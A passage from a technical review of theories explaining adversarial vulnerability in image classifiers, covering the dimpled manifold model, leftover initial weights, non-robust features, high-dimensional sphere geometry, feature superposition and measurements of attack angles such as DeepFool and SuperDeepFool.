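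The dimples can stay shallow if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, because the boundary then has to bend only slightly between neighbouring points with different labels. The same steepness makes adversarial perturbations small, since a short vertical step changes the score a lot. The vertical direction would also explain why the perturbations look like noise, since an attack that gets a cat classified as guacamole (the paper's example) moves the image at right angles to the direction in which real pictures of guacamole lie.

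The direct evidence for the two phases comes mainly from data on a line in a plane and on a sheet in a cube, where the boundary's movement is visible. Shamir and colleagues also tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary while training ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The distance fell quickly over the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fluctuated without falling further. This fits a clinging phase, but the distance alone does not show whether the nearest boundary lies off the manifold or along it. The distance was also already small before training began.

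### Weights that training never changes

Two years later, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that steep off-manifold slopes exist in one simple case. Their data lie exactly in a flat subspace P that passes through the origin. The input space has n dimensions and P has codimension c. The network has h hidden units and computes

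N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i · x),

where w_i holds the input weights of unit i and u_i is its output weight. The sign of N(x) gives the class. Training changes only the w_i, which start as random draws with variance 1/n, while each u_i stays fixed at 1/√h or −1/√h.

The mechanism follows from a single derivative. The training loss for an input x with label y = ±1 is log(1 + e^{−yN(x)}). If unit i is active, meaning that w_i · x is positive, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_i is

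−y u_i x / (1 + e^{yN(x)}).

The derivative with respect to w_i is a number times x, and that number is zero if the unit is inactive. Every update to w_i is therefore a combination of training inputs and lies in P. The part of w_i perpendicular to P keeps its random initial value throughout training. It also has no influence on training, because it does not change the dot product of w_i with an input in P.

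An attacker who leaves P does feel the effect of these leftover weights. At a point x₀ in P, the gradient of N is the sum of u_i w_i over the active units. If a of the h units are active, the perpendicular part of this sum adds up a random vectors, each with c components of variance 1/n and multiplied by 1/√h or −1/√h. Its typical length is therefore

√(a/h · c/n).

The theorem guarantees at least 71% of this length, with probability at least 1 − e^{−c/16}. The slope is larger when more of the input dimensions lie outside P.

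Reducing CIFAR-10 to the 216 directions that hold 95% of its variance gives c = 2,856. With half the units active, the perpendicular slope is about 0.68. If N(x₀) = 5, a confidence of 99.3%, a perpendicular step of about 7 should bring the score to zero if the slope stays constant. An image whose values are all about 1 in size has a length of 55, so the perturbation is about 13% as long as the image. Real networks on CIFAR-10 are far more fragile, with typical minimal perturbations well under 1% of an image's length. Leftover weights in a two-layer network explain only part of that fragility.

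A steep slope does not prove that the label changes, because hidden units can switch on or off along the way. To prove that it does, Melamed and colleagues construct a perturbation. For an input with a positive score, they add up the perpendicular parts of w_i over all units with negative output weights and subtract those of the units with positive output weights. This perturbation raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight and lowers the input to every unit with a positive one. For inputs with a negative score, they reverse the direction. The same direction therefore works for every point in P, up to sign and length, so it is a simple example of a universal perturbation.

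This second theorem requires c ≥ 32(h − 1) log(h²n), a condition the paper attributes to the method of proof. In the CIFAR-10 illustration, this condition allows at most eight hidden units. The proven upper limit on the perturbation's length is also loose. With N(x₀) = 5 and a quarter of the units both active and of the helpful sign, the limit is about 235, over four times the length of the image. The theorem is informative about how perturbations scale with dimension, but does not predict their size in practical networks.

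The proof holds for any number of data points and any arrangement of them within P. Extending it to curved manifolds is an open problem. The main obstacle is that inputs from a curved manifold can together span most of the input space, so training on one part of the manifold changes weights that are perpendicular to another part.

The leftover weights also produce a dimpled boundary. Let g be the perpendicular slope above a point x in P. At height t the score is roughly N(x) + tg, which is zero at t = −N(x)/g. The boundary therefore lies below the data where the score is positive and above them where it is negative, as in the pictures by Shamir and colleagues. But it develops differently during training. Before training, the score of an input of length √n typically has a magnitude of about 0.7, so in the CIFAR-10 illustration the boundary starts at a distance of about 1. As training raises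 the score to 5, the boundary moves away to a distance of about 7. This model has no clinging phase, because the boundary is closest to the data at the start.

Melamed and colleagues analyse two remedies, the first of which is to start with smaller weights. If their initial variance is 1/(2n²) instead of 1/n, the perpendicular slope is at most 1/√n with high probability, so a perturbation must be about as long as the image itself. The second is L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. After T steps with step size η and penalty λ, the perpendicular weights are multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T.

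The second remedy may have little effect at ordinary settings. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 for about 12,000 steps, which would shrink the perpendicular weights by only about 1%.

Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on three-layer networks, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Smaller initial weights in the first layer lengthened the perturbations needed for attacks outside this subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks inside it. This is good evidence that initial weights cause some off-manifold vulnerability, at least when the data lie exactly in a subspace.

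### The gap between input dimension and data dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that initial weights are the main cause. They rely on an earlier theorem about indefinite training, in which the weights inside the subspace grow without limit while the perpendicular weights stay unchanged and eventually become negligible in comparison. On this view, the vulnerability in the 2023 theorem comes from starting with large weights and stopping training early.

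Melamed and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer to this objection. The loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so training effectively stops once the lowest score reaches about log² n. Practical networks may therefore never get near the limit described in the objection. Haldar and colleagues accept that initial weights matter when training is finite.

In Haldar and colleagues' own model, the network remains vulnerable even after training converges. The data form several clusters, each with a single label. Each cluster is a d-dimensional patch with its own random shift, which is the same for every point in the cluster and extends into all n dimensions. The network learns weights along these shifts. Because the shift is constant within a cluster, these weights act during training like constants added to the score. But an attacker can change the input in those directions.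 Haldar and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence labels new data correctly, but that the perturbation needed to fool it gets shorter as the gap n − d grows. Under the L-infinity norm, its size tends to zero.

The gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension is large for real images. Haldar and colleagues estimate that MNIST has between 13 and 38 intrinsic dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 between 9 and 32 out of 3,072, depending on the method. In their explanation, every cluster has one label, so its shift is a reliable clue to the class and the network learns to use it. The attack exploits this real pattern in the training data. This mechanism differs from the idea that data leave the off-manifold directions unconstrained.

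Salvatore and colleagues approach the gap from the other side, by measuring how many dimensions a network's classes occupy. For each class they consider all inputs to which the network gives a probability above 0.9. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples,

(Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²,

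where the λ_j are the variances along the principal axes. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and n if they vary equally in all n directions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the region belonging to a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the region belonging to "a photo of a bedroom".

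Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were more robust, but it is less clear which causes the other. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so if the cat region passes close to most noise images, samples that start from noise will automatically have a high participation ratio. The high ratio may therefore reflect the vulnerability rather than explain it. The supporting calculation, which models the regions as random ellipsoids, also puts a random image at a distance of about 7 from a full-dimensional region, roughly 70 times the typical minimal perturbation on CIFAR-10.

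### Testing the models against each other

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same network, but they lead to different predictions.

| Model | Why the boundary is close | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pockets | Scores are highly non-linear | Most inputs very near an adversarial example get the correct label |
| Boundary tilting | The classifier overfits along low-variance directions | Stronger regularisation lengthens minimal perturbations |
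| Codimension | Training examples cover little of the tube around the data | Extra input dimensions hurt learners that are reliable only near training points, but not nearest-neighbour classifiers |
| Dimpled manifold | Training pushes the boundary towards the data | The distance to the boundary falls early in training, and attacks confined to the manifold need much longer perturbations |
| Leftover weights | Initial weights perpendicular to the data survive training | Smaller initial weights lengthen off-manifold perturbations only |
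| Cluster shifts | The network uses offsets between clusters | Vulnerability persists after very long training, whatever the initial weights |

Haldar and colleagues infer that raising the resolution of images without adding useful detail makes networks more vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin tested something close to this by enlarging images of digits, and the size of the perturbations relative to the images hardly changed. The two findings do not contradict each other outright, because Tanay and Griffin used a linear classifier and Haldar and colleagues studied a two-layer network. The network in the theorem also learns to use a separate offset for each cluster of images, and enlarging a digit adds no such offset. The number of extra dimensions seems to matter less than how the classifier has learned to use them.

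The dimpled manifold model faces a similar difficulty. It explains why the boundary stays close to the data manifold by the dimension of the data and the way training updates push the boundary, and hardly at all by what the images contain. Before the model appeared, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had built a "robust dataset" of altered images, on which ordinary training produces a fairly robust network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they call this dataset a counterexample to any claim that some part of standard training causes adversarial examples regardless of the dataset. The altered images have as many pixels as the originals, so the dimpled manifold model needs another reason for the boundary to stay farther from them.

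Shamir and colleagues do not discuss this dataset, but they do respond to the broader view behind it, that networks rely on informative features which people overlook. They regard the two accounts as complementary and suggest that the off-manifold directions correspond to those overlooked features. If so, the directions carry information about the class, whereas in the cube picture they are extra dimensions in which the boundary can bend. Their measurements on real images are also mixed, since on two of three datasets the perturbations were less perpendicular to the estimated manifold than random directions would be.

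## Why adversarial directions may carry real class information

Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. The third explanation of adversarial directions starts from this fact, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives its best-known version. If some predictive patterns are faint, a classifier that relies on them will change its answer when an attacker alters them slightly. The adversarial direction then carries information that helps the classifier on ordinary inputs, and it need not lead away from the data.

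### A faint feature that decides the class

Suppose each input consists of two features that vary independently within each class. Feature 1 has a mean of +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Feature 2 has means of +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only feature 1 gets 16% of inputs wrong because the classes overlap. The gap between the class means is ten times smaller for feature 2, but it is 20 standard deviations wide, so a classifier that uses only feature 2 makes practically no errors.

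For normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier is linear with weights Σ⁻¹μ. When the features are independent, each weight is the mean divided by the variance:

w₁ = 1/1² = 1 and w₂ = 0.1/0.01² = 1,000.

The boundary normal therefore lies within 0.06 degrees of the feature 2 axis. At the mean of class A, the point (1, 0.1), the score is 1 + 100 = 101, so the margin is 101/√(1² + 1000²), or about 0.101. The minimal perturbation moves feature 2 from 0.1 to just below zero and hardly changes feature 1. The perturbed point lies in an empty gap, about ten standard deviations from both class means along feature 2.

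A step of 0.2 in the feature 2 direction crosses this gap and ends at (1, −0.1). At that point, feature 2 has a typical value for class B, and feature 1 is two standard deviations above class B's mean. Class B's density there is about 14% of its peak, while inputs from class A practically never occur there. A person who could perceive only feature 1 would see no change and call the result an adversarial example.

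The same perturbation also looks like evidence for the off-manifold explanations. The line along which these data vary most accounts for 99.7% of their variance, and the perturbation is at 87 degrees to it. A researcher who took that line for the data manifold would conclude that the perturbation points almost straight off the manifold. Tanay and Griffin's deviation angle, the angle between the boundary normal and the line joining the class means, is 84 degrees. They attribute such tilts to overfitting, but the tilted boundary here is the most accurate one possible, so a low-variance direction can be adversarial and still carry class information.

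### The directions networks classify with

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for this overlap in real image networks. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the boundary with that class, and measured the boundary's curvature there. Averaging over the images gave a set of directions for each class, ranked from the most curved to the flattest.

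Moving along a strongly curved direction changed the score of the associated class in much the same way whatever the starting image, while moving along the flattest directions barely affected the scores. For example, adding a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer made a network trained on CIFAR-10 label it a frog. The consistent effect of the curved directions helps explain why universal perturbations push most images into a few classes, a pattern their discoverers had reported but not explained.

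Jetley and colleagues found that subtracting a pattern often had a similar effect to adding it. They suggest that networks learn from natural images to ignore the sign of a contrast, since a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds.

They then kept only the images' components in a chosen set of directions. A fairly small number of the most curved directions was often enough to determine the network's classification, and this was largely true of new images as well as training images. Adversarial perturbations from several attacks also had most of their length in the subspaces most useful for classification.

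Part of this result is true by construction. If a network's scores change along a direction, the network uses that direction to classify and an attacker can exploit it, whatever the network has learned. The accuracy on new images is more informative, because a network cannot label new images correctly from components that contain no class information. It is also evidence against overfitting as the cause, since training and test accuracy were nearly identical for the most curved directions and diverged only when less sensitive directions were included. Still, a subspace that contains class information can also contain combinations of directions that never occur in real images, and an attack may use those.

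If networks need the directions in which they are vulnerable, defences that discard those directions should reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early image network, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They shrank each photograph from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged it again before classification. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations made for the unprotected network changed 42% of the labels instead of all of them, but making them ten times as long raised this to 88%. The longer perturbations were still less than 2% as long as the images, so the defence gave little protection.

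### Margins along informative directions

Jetley and colleagues found their directions by examining trained networks. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead built data whose informative direction they knew beforehand. Each input had 100 dimensions. Its position along one hidden direction determined its class, and the other 99 directions contained only random noise. A network with ten hidden layers, trained on 10,000 of these inputs, classified every test input correctly.

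The researchers then confined DeepFool to chosen subspaces and measured the margin in each. The median margin was 2.50 along the informative direction and 12.36 when the attack could use any combination of the other 99 directions. If the boundary were flat, these medians would put its normal about 11 degrees from the informative direction, whereas a random direction would typically be about 84 degrees away.

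The noise in this experiment spread the training examples along every uninformative direction. The off-manifold explanations concern directions in which the data do not vary at all, and a second experiment created such directions in real images. The researchers removed fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training images by keeping only the lowest quarter of the frequency components. A convolutional network trained on these blurred images had large margins in the high-frequency directions, although the training images did not vary along them. Training an ordinary network on the blurred images for a few more epochs had the same effect.

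This is difficult to explain with leftover weights, because training in Melamed and colleagues' model never changes the weights perpendicular to the data. The experiment does not contradict their theorem, which covers only two-layer networks without convolutions, but it does show that a deep network can become insensitive to directions in which its training data do not vary.

The CIFAR-10 network trained on normal images labelled only 27% of blurred images correctly, so it had evidently been using fine detail. A network trained on blurred images was only about three percentage points less accurate than the first network on normal images. Much of the information in the fine detail was therefore also available in the blurred images.

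For MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small in low-frequency directions and large in high-frequency ones. To find out whether the network's design caused this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The small margins moved to the high frequencies, though the new pattern did not exactly mirror the old one. The location of class information in the data therefore strongly influences where the boundary comes close. Since natural photographs vary most at low frequencies, the ImageNet result also conflicts with the idea that boundaries come close only in directions where the data hardly vary. But each measurement covered several directions at once, so a low-frequency subspace could still include some directions in which photographs vary little.

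Networks do not use every informative direction. In another artificial dataset, a small offset in one direction separated the classes with a single flat boundary. In a second direction, the classes alternated in widely spaced layers, so a boundary midway between each pair of layers would have a margin of 5. When the offset was below 0.2, the network made almost no use of it and relied on the layers. Above 0.5, the network switched to the offset, even though the margin near the switch was about a tenth as large. Networks can learn a faint pattern with a simple boundary instead of a stronger pattern that needs a complicated one.

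### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any rule that assigns a number f(x) to an image x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs each image to make y · f(x) as small as the perturbation budget allows.

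In the two-feature example, the average is 0.71 for feature 1 and 0.995 for feature 2, so feature 2 is more useful. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reduce the average to 0.57 for feature 1 and −0.995 for feature 2, which makes feature 2 non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They chose a target class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinarily trained network assign the image to that class, and changed the image's label to match. For example, a picture of a dog might receive an imperceptible perturbation towards "cat" and the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

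The experiment had two versions. One assigned target classes at random, so the visible content of an image was almost unrelated to its new label. The other used a fixed rule that, for instance, relabeled every dog as a "cat". A network that learned the visible content under the fixed rule would classify real dogs as cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

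| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish the classes in unaltered images.

The two-feature example reproduces this result. Suppose an attacker moves every input by 0.2 along feature 2 into the other class's range and swaps its label. The inputs labelled A now have means of −1 for feature 1 and +0.1 for feature 2, so the best weights become −1 and 1,000. The new classifier's weight on feature 1 has the wrong sign, but it still labels almost every unaltered input correctly because feature 2 outweighs feature 1.

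Ilyas and colleagues made the "robust dataset" described earlier in the opposite experiment, where they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activity as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. When they used an ordinary network instead, the classifier trained on the resulting images was accurate but had almost no robustness. The robustness of classifiers trained on the robust dataset therefore came from the features that the images preserved, not from the procedure for altering them.

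### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might also slightly alter robust features, so that the visible content would help predict the new labels. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that this leakage could explain a small amount of the accuracy with random targets. It cannot explain the accuracy under the fixed rule, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

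Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial perturbations from which a new network cannot learn to classify clean images. These perturbations also fail to transfer, meaning they do not fool other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist and that non-robust features need not be the only cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that their theory leaves out adversarial examples that do not directly use predictive features, or "adversarial bugs". The relabelling experiment therefore shows that the perturbations of one standard attack contain class information, but not that every adversarial direction does.

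The experiment would succeed even if each perturbation combined a modest part that is informative about the class with a much larger part that is not. Test accuracy therefore does not measure how much of a perturbation's length is informative.

The 43.7% accuracy in this experiment is also hard to reconcile with the simplest off-manifold explanation, in which all clean images lie in a flat subspace and every perturbation is exactly perpendicular to it. Clean images would then have no component in the perturbed directions, so a network that had learned to classify by those components alone could only guess. Positions within the subspace would not help under the fixed rule, because they would point to the wrong classes.

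A direction can be perpendicular to the data near one image and still distinguish that image's class from another if the data manifold consists of separate clusters, each with its own offset, as in Haldar and colleagues' model. An attack that adds another class's offset to an image moves the image off its own cluster's part of the manifold. Clean images of the other class have the same offset, so a network that learns it from relabelled images can use it to classify clean ones.

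### Errors on concentric spheres

Adversarial examples can also lie exactly on the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this with two classes of points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

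An attack that searched for errors on the manifold moved a point by gradient steps that increased the network's loss, and after each step rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre. The point therefore stayed on its own sphere and kept its true class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

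Gilmer and colleagues proved that rare errors on a high-dimensional sphere must be close to most points. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The error region that is farthest from other points on average is a single cap around a pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area comes within a short distance of most points. With n = 500, the bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for 1 in 10 million. The network's 0.18 is not far below the best that geometry allows at such low error rates.

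These errors show that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. They do not show that adversarial directions carry class information, because the class depends only on the distance from the centre, which the attack never changes. The shortest path across the boundary may also leave the sphere. An ideal boundary halfway between the spheres would be only 0.15 outward from every point on the inner sphere.

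Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that Gilmer and colleagues had under-sampled the spheres. When they sampled simpler manifolds densely, they found adversarial examples even where the network classified the manifold itself perfectly. One of Gilmer and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. It used a network that squares its hidden values, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid. Trained on 50 million points, the network separated the spheres perfectly. Trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that fix the ellipsoid's shape were outside the correct range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number).

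Dense sampling is impossible on a sphere with 499 dimensions, because placing a training point within 0.5 of every point on the inner sphere would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ points. The ellipsoid network succeeded with 50 million because its form suits the problem, while the ReLU network still made errors after training on the same number. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also argues that a modest number of points can give a nearly perfect robust classifier. In high dimensions, random points on the inner sphere are almost all about √2 apart and points on the outer sphere are farther apart, so linking points closer than a suitable threshold picks out the inner sphere. Errors on the spheres therefore come from having too little data for the particular model.

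The spheres are also a poor model of photographs. Each sphere has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, so 99.8% of a random direction's squared length lies along the manifold. If CIFAR-10 images have a dimension as low as Haldar and colleagues estimate, nearly all of that squared length would be off the manifold. David Stutz and colleagues have reported on-manifold adversarial examples for images too, but we can't infer from the spheres how common these should be.

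Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not explain the vulnerability of image networks. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from data points. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. MNIST networks could therefore be much more robust without becoming more accurate.

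### Interference between stored features

Another explanation traces adversarial directions to the way a network stores information. A layer with d numbers has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose the layer stores feature i with strength a_i along the unit vector v_i. When a later layer reads off feature j, it gets

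a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum covers all the other features. This sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent, but an attacker can choose many small changes that all add to it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that adversarial vulnerability in small networks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that networks can learn negative biases that cancel small amounts of interference, but an attacker can raise the total interference beyond what these biases can cancel.

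Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. Their linear network had to compress the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. They could recompute the correct answer after every attack to confirm that the true class had not changed.

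Suppose that in a small version of this task, six classes, A to F, share a two-dimensional layer, with their vectors spaced 60 degrees apart in order around a circle. An input has evidence of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for each of the others. The shortest perturbation that takes it to the boundary with B has a length of 0.14, compared with 0.35 if each class had its own perpendicular direction.

Changes to the evidence for A and B make up only 17% of the shorter perturbation's squared length. The largest changes increase the evidence for C and decrease the evidence for F, which tilts the stored vector towards B. At the boundary, the evidence is about 0.76 for A and 0.34 for B, so the correct answer is still clearly A.

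Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations that a standard attack found with the theoretically best ones, in networks with 6 to 90 classes and a third as many dimensions. The average cosine between them was 0.92 to 0.97, against about zero for random directions. This match is weak evidence for superposition, because the theoretically best direction is the normal to a linear network's decision boundary, which a good attack under the L2 norm should find whether or not features overlap. Superposition explains why that normal involves evidence for classes that have nothing to do with the decision.

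Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted structure in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with a narrow layer added before the output. Narrow layers are common. ResNet-18, for example, calculates the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. The researchers describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, and see their account as complementing the others.

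Unlike the off-manifold explanations, the superposition account does not require directions in which the data fail to vary. Overlap inside the network is enough, even if the inputs vary in every dimension. The account also differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, because most of the perturbation in the six-class example changes evidence about classes other than A and B. That change helps B only because of how this network stores the classes. In a network with perpendicular class directions, it would not affect the comparison between A and B.

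The two accounts also differ on why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to predictive features that different networks learn from the same data. They found that architectures which learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with perturbations made for another network. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Correlations in the data help determine those arrangements, so networks trained on similar data can have the same interference. A perturbation that fools several networks may exploit a shared way of storing features, so transfer alone does not show that the perturbation carries information about the class it imitates.

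## Whether real attacks meet the boundary at a right angle

The theorem about right angles covers only exact L2-minimal perturbations. Real attacks approximate this minimum, because finding it exactly is generally intractable for a deep network, as Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. Whether their perturbations also meet the boundary at a right angle therefore has to be measured. Two teams have measured the angles, and their results seem to conflict. One team corrected an attack until its perturbations pointed much closer to the boundary normal, while the other found that straight paths from images to their adversarial examples cross the boundary obliquely.

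### Angle and length

Suppose an input lies at a distance m from a flat boundary. A straight path that makes an angle α with the normal reaches the boundary after a length

ℓ = m/cos α.

A path 10 degrees from the normal to the boundary is 1.5% longer than the shortest path, one at 25 degrees is 10% longer, and one at 60 degrees is twice as long. An attack can therefore find nearly the shortest perturbation and still meet the boundary at an angle far from 90 degrees. For comparison, a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 is typically about 89 degrees from the normal.

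The formula can also be used to bound the angle from the perturbation lengths. If one attack finds a perturbation of length 0.09 and another finds one of length 0.12, the margin is at most 0.09, and on a flat boundary the second perturbation must be at least 41 degrees from the normal. The formula is only a rough guide where the boundary curves.

### DeepFool's angles and their correction

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear, by gradually shortening its perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A minimal perturbation ends on the boundary, so any shortening should restore the original label. DeepFool's perturbations mostly kept working until they had shrunk to about 90% of their length. DeepFool deliberately adds only 2%. Most of the excess arises because the attack stops at the first misclassified point it reaches,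 which may lie well past the boundary.

To measure the angle, the researchers then rescaled each perturbation until it ended on the boundary and computed the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient there. For minimal perturbations the cosines should cluster around 1, but DeepFool's did not. The researchers also plotted the cosines for two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and FMN, without reporting averages, but the lengths of the perturbations indirectly indicate their angles. On a larger network, Wide ResNet-28-10, the median length was 0.12 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.11 for FMN, compared with 0.09 for the researchers' own attack. On a flat boundary, these medians would correspond to angles of at least 41 and 35 degrees from the perpendicular.

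Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, corrects the direction by keeping only the part of the perturbation r that lies along g, the gradient of F at x + r. This part is

(r · g/‖g‖²) g.

Projecting the perturbation r onto the gradient g multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle between them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that repeating this step alone either aligns the perturbation with the gradient or shrinks it to zero, so they alternate it with DeepFool steps.

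The table gives the cosine between the final perturbation and the gradient at its end point, for several ways of alternating the two kinds of step.

| Attack | LeNet | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| One DeepFool step, one projection | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| One DeepFool step, three projections | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Three DeepFool steps, one projection | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
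| DeepFool until the label changes, one projection | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The last version cut the median perturbation on CIFAR-10 from DeepFool's 0.15 to 0.10 in a test on another small convolutional network. If both perturbations ended on a flat boundary, DeepFool's would be at least 48 degrees from the boundary's normal.

DeepFool's perturbations for LeNet have a cosine of 0.89 with the boundary's normal, an angle of 27 degrees, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe them as orthogonal to the boundary. For ResNet-18 the cosine is 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. That direction is still far from random, since the cosine is about eight times the chance baseline of 0.018.

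These cosines probably exaggerate DeepFool's error, because the gradient past the boundary may not point along the boundary normal. On a flat boundary, a cosine of 0.21 would make DeepFool's perturbations for Wide ResNet-28-10 almost five times as long as the margin. Their median length is 0.26 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.19 in another, so the margin would be about 0.05 or 0.04. None of the seven attacks in the first comparison had a median below 0.09. Either all seven attacks miss much shorter perturbations, or the gradient changes direction sharply near the boundary.

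The corrected attack provides evidence that the gradient changes direction. In its published form, the attack always ends with a projection, so its perturbation is exactly parallel to the gradient at the last point that DeepFool reached. For ResNet-18, the cosine between this perturbation and the gradient at the final point is 0.72. If the rival class is the same at both points, the gradient turns by about 44 degrees between them.

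Other measurements in the paper make such a turn plausible. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the gradient's maximum rate of change per unit of distance averaged 74 times the gradient's length. At that rate, a step of 0.1 in the most curved direction would change the gradient by over seven times its length. For a network adversarially trained with SuperDeepFool, the average rate was 1.7 times the gradient's length.

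This qualifies the idea that deep networks are almost linear near an image, which is supported by how few steps DeepFool needs. The number of steps depends on how steadily the score falls along the path, which only the part of the gradient along the path affects. The rest of the gradient can change a great deal between the image and the boundary, and when it does, the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the normal at the boundary.

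### Paths between images

*Persistent Classification* estimates the normal from nearby points on the boundary rather than from the gradient at the crossing point. The paper draws straight lines from test images to other test images and to adversarial examples, and finds where each line crosses the boundary. Around each crossing point, it takes 5,000 random samples with a standard deviation of one millionth. It then attacks each sample to push it across the boundary and finds where the sample's path crosses. This gives 5,000 points on a tiny patch of boundary.

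If the patch is flat, the points vary in every direction except along its normal. A singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the points vary along them, so the researchers took the direction with the least variation as the normal. They put the precision of this estimate at 0.003 but noted that the decomposition is hard to compute accurately when the smallest singular values are close to zero.

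Straight lines between test images crossed the boundary obliquely. Lines to adversarial examples also crossed it obliquely, though they tended to come closer to a right angle. The gradients used in training and those used in the attack were not perpendicular to the boundary either. The paper plots these angles but gives no average, so they can't be compared numerically with DeepFool's cosines.

The paper does not name the dataset for this experiment, but the method suggests it was MNIST. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, so 5,000 samples are enough to determine a single normal. Images from ImageNet, the paper's other dataset, have well over 100,000 dimensions, so 5,000 samples would have no variation in most directions.

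Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, repeats the experiment and adds a plot of two paths, one from a handwritten 4 to a 6 and one from a 4 to an adversarial 6, which also suggests that the dataset is MNIST. Neither work names the attack used in the angle experiment. The earlier MNIST experiments in *Persistent Classification* used two attacks, one that takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient and another, L-BFGS, that searches for a small perturbation.

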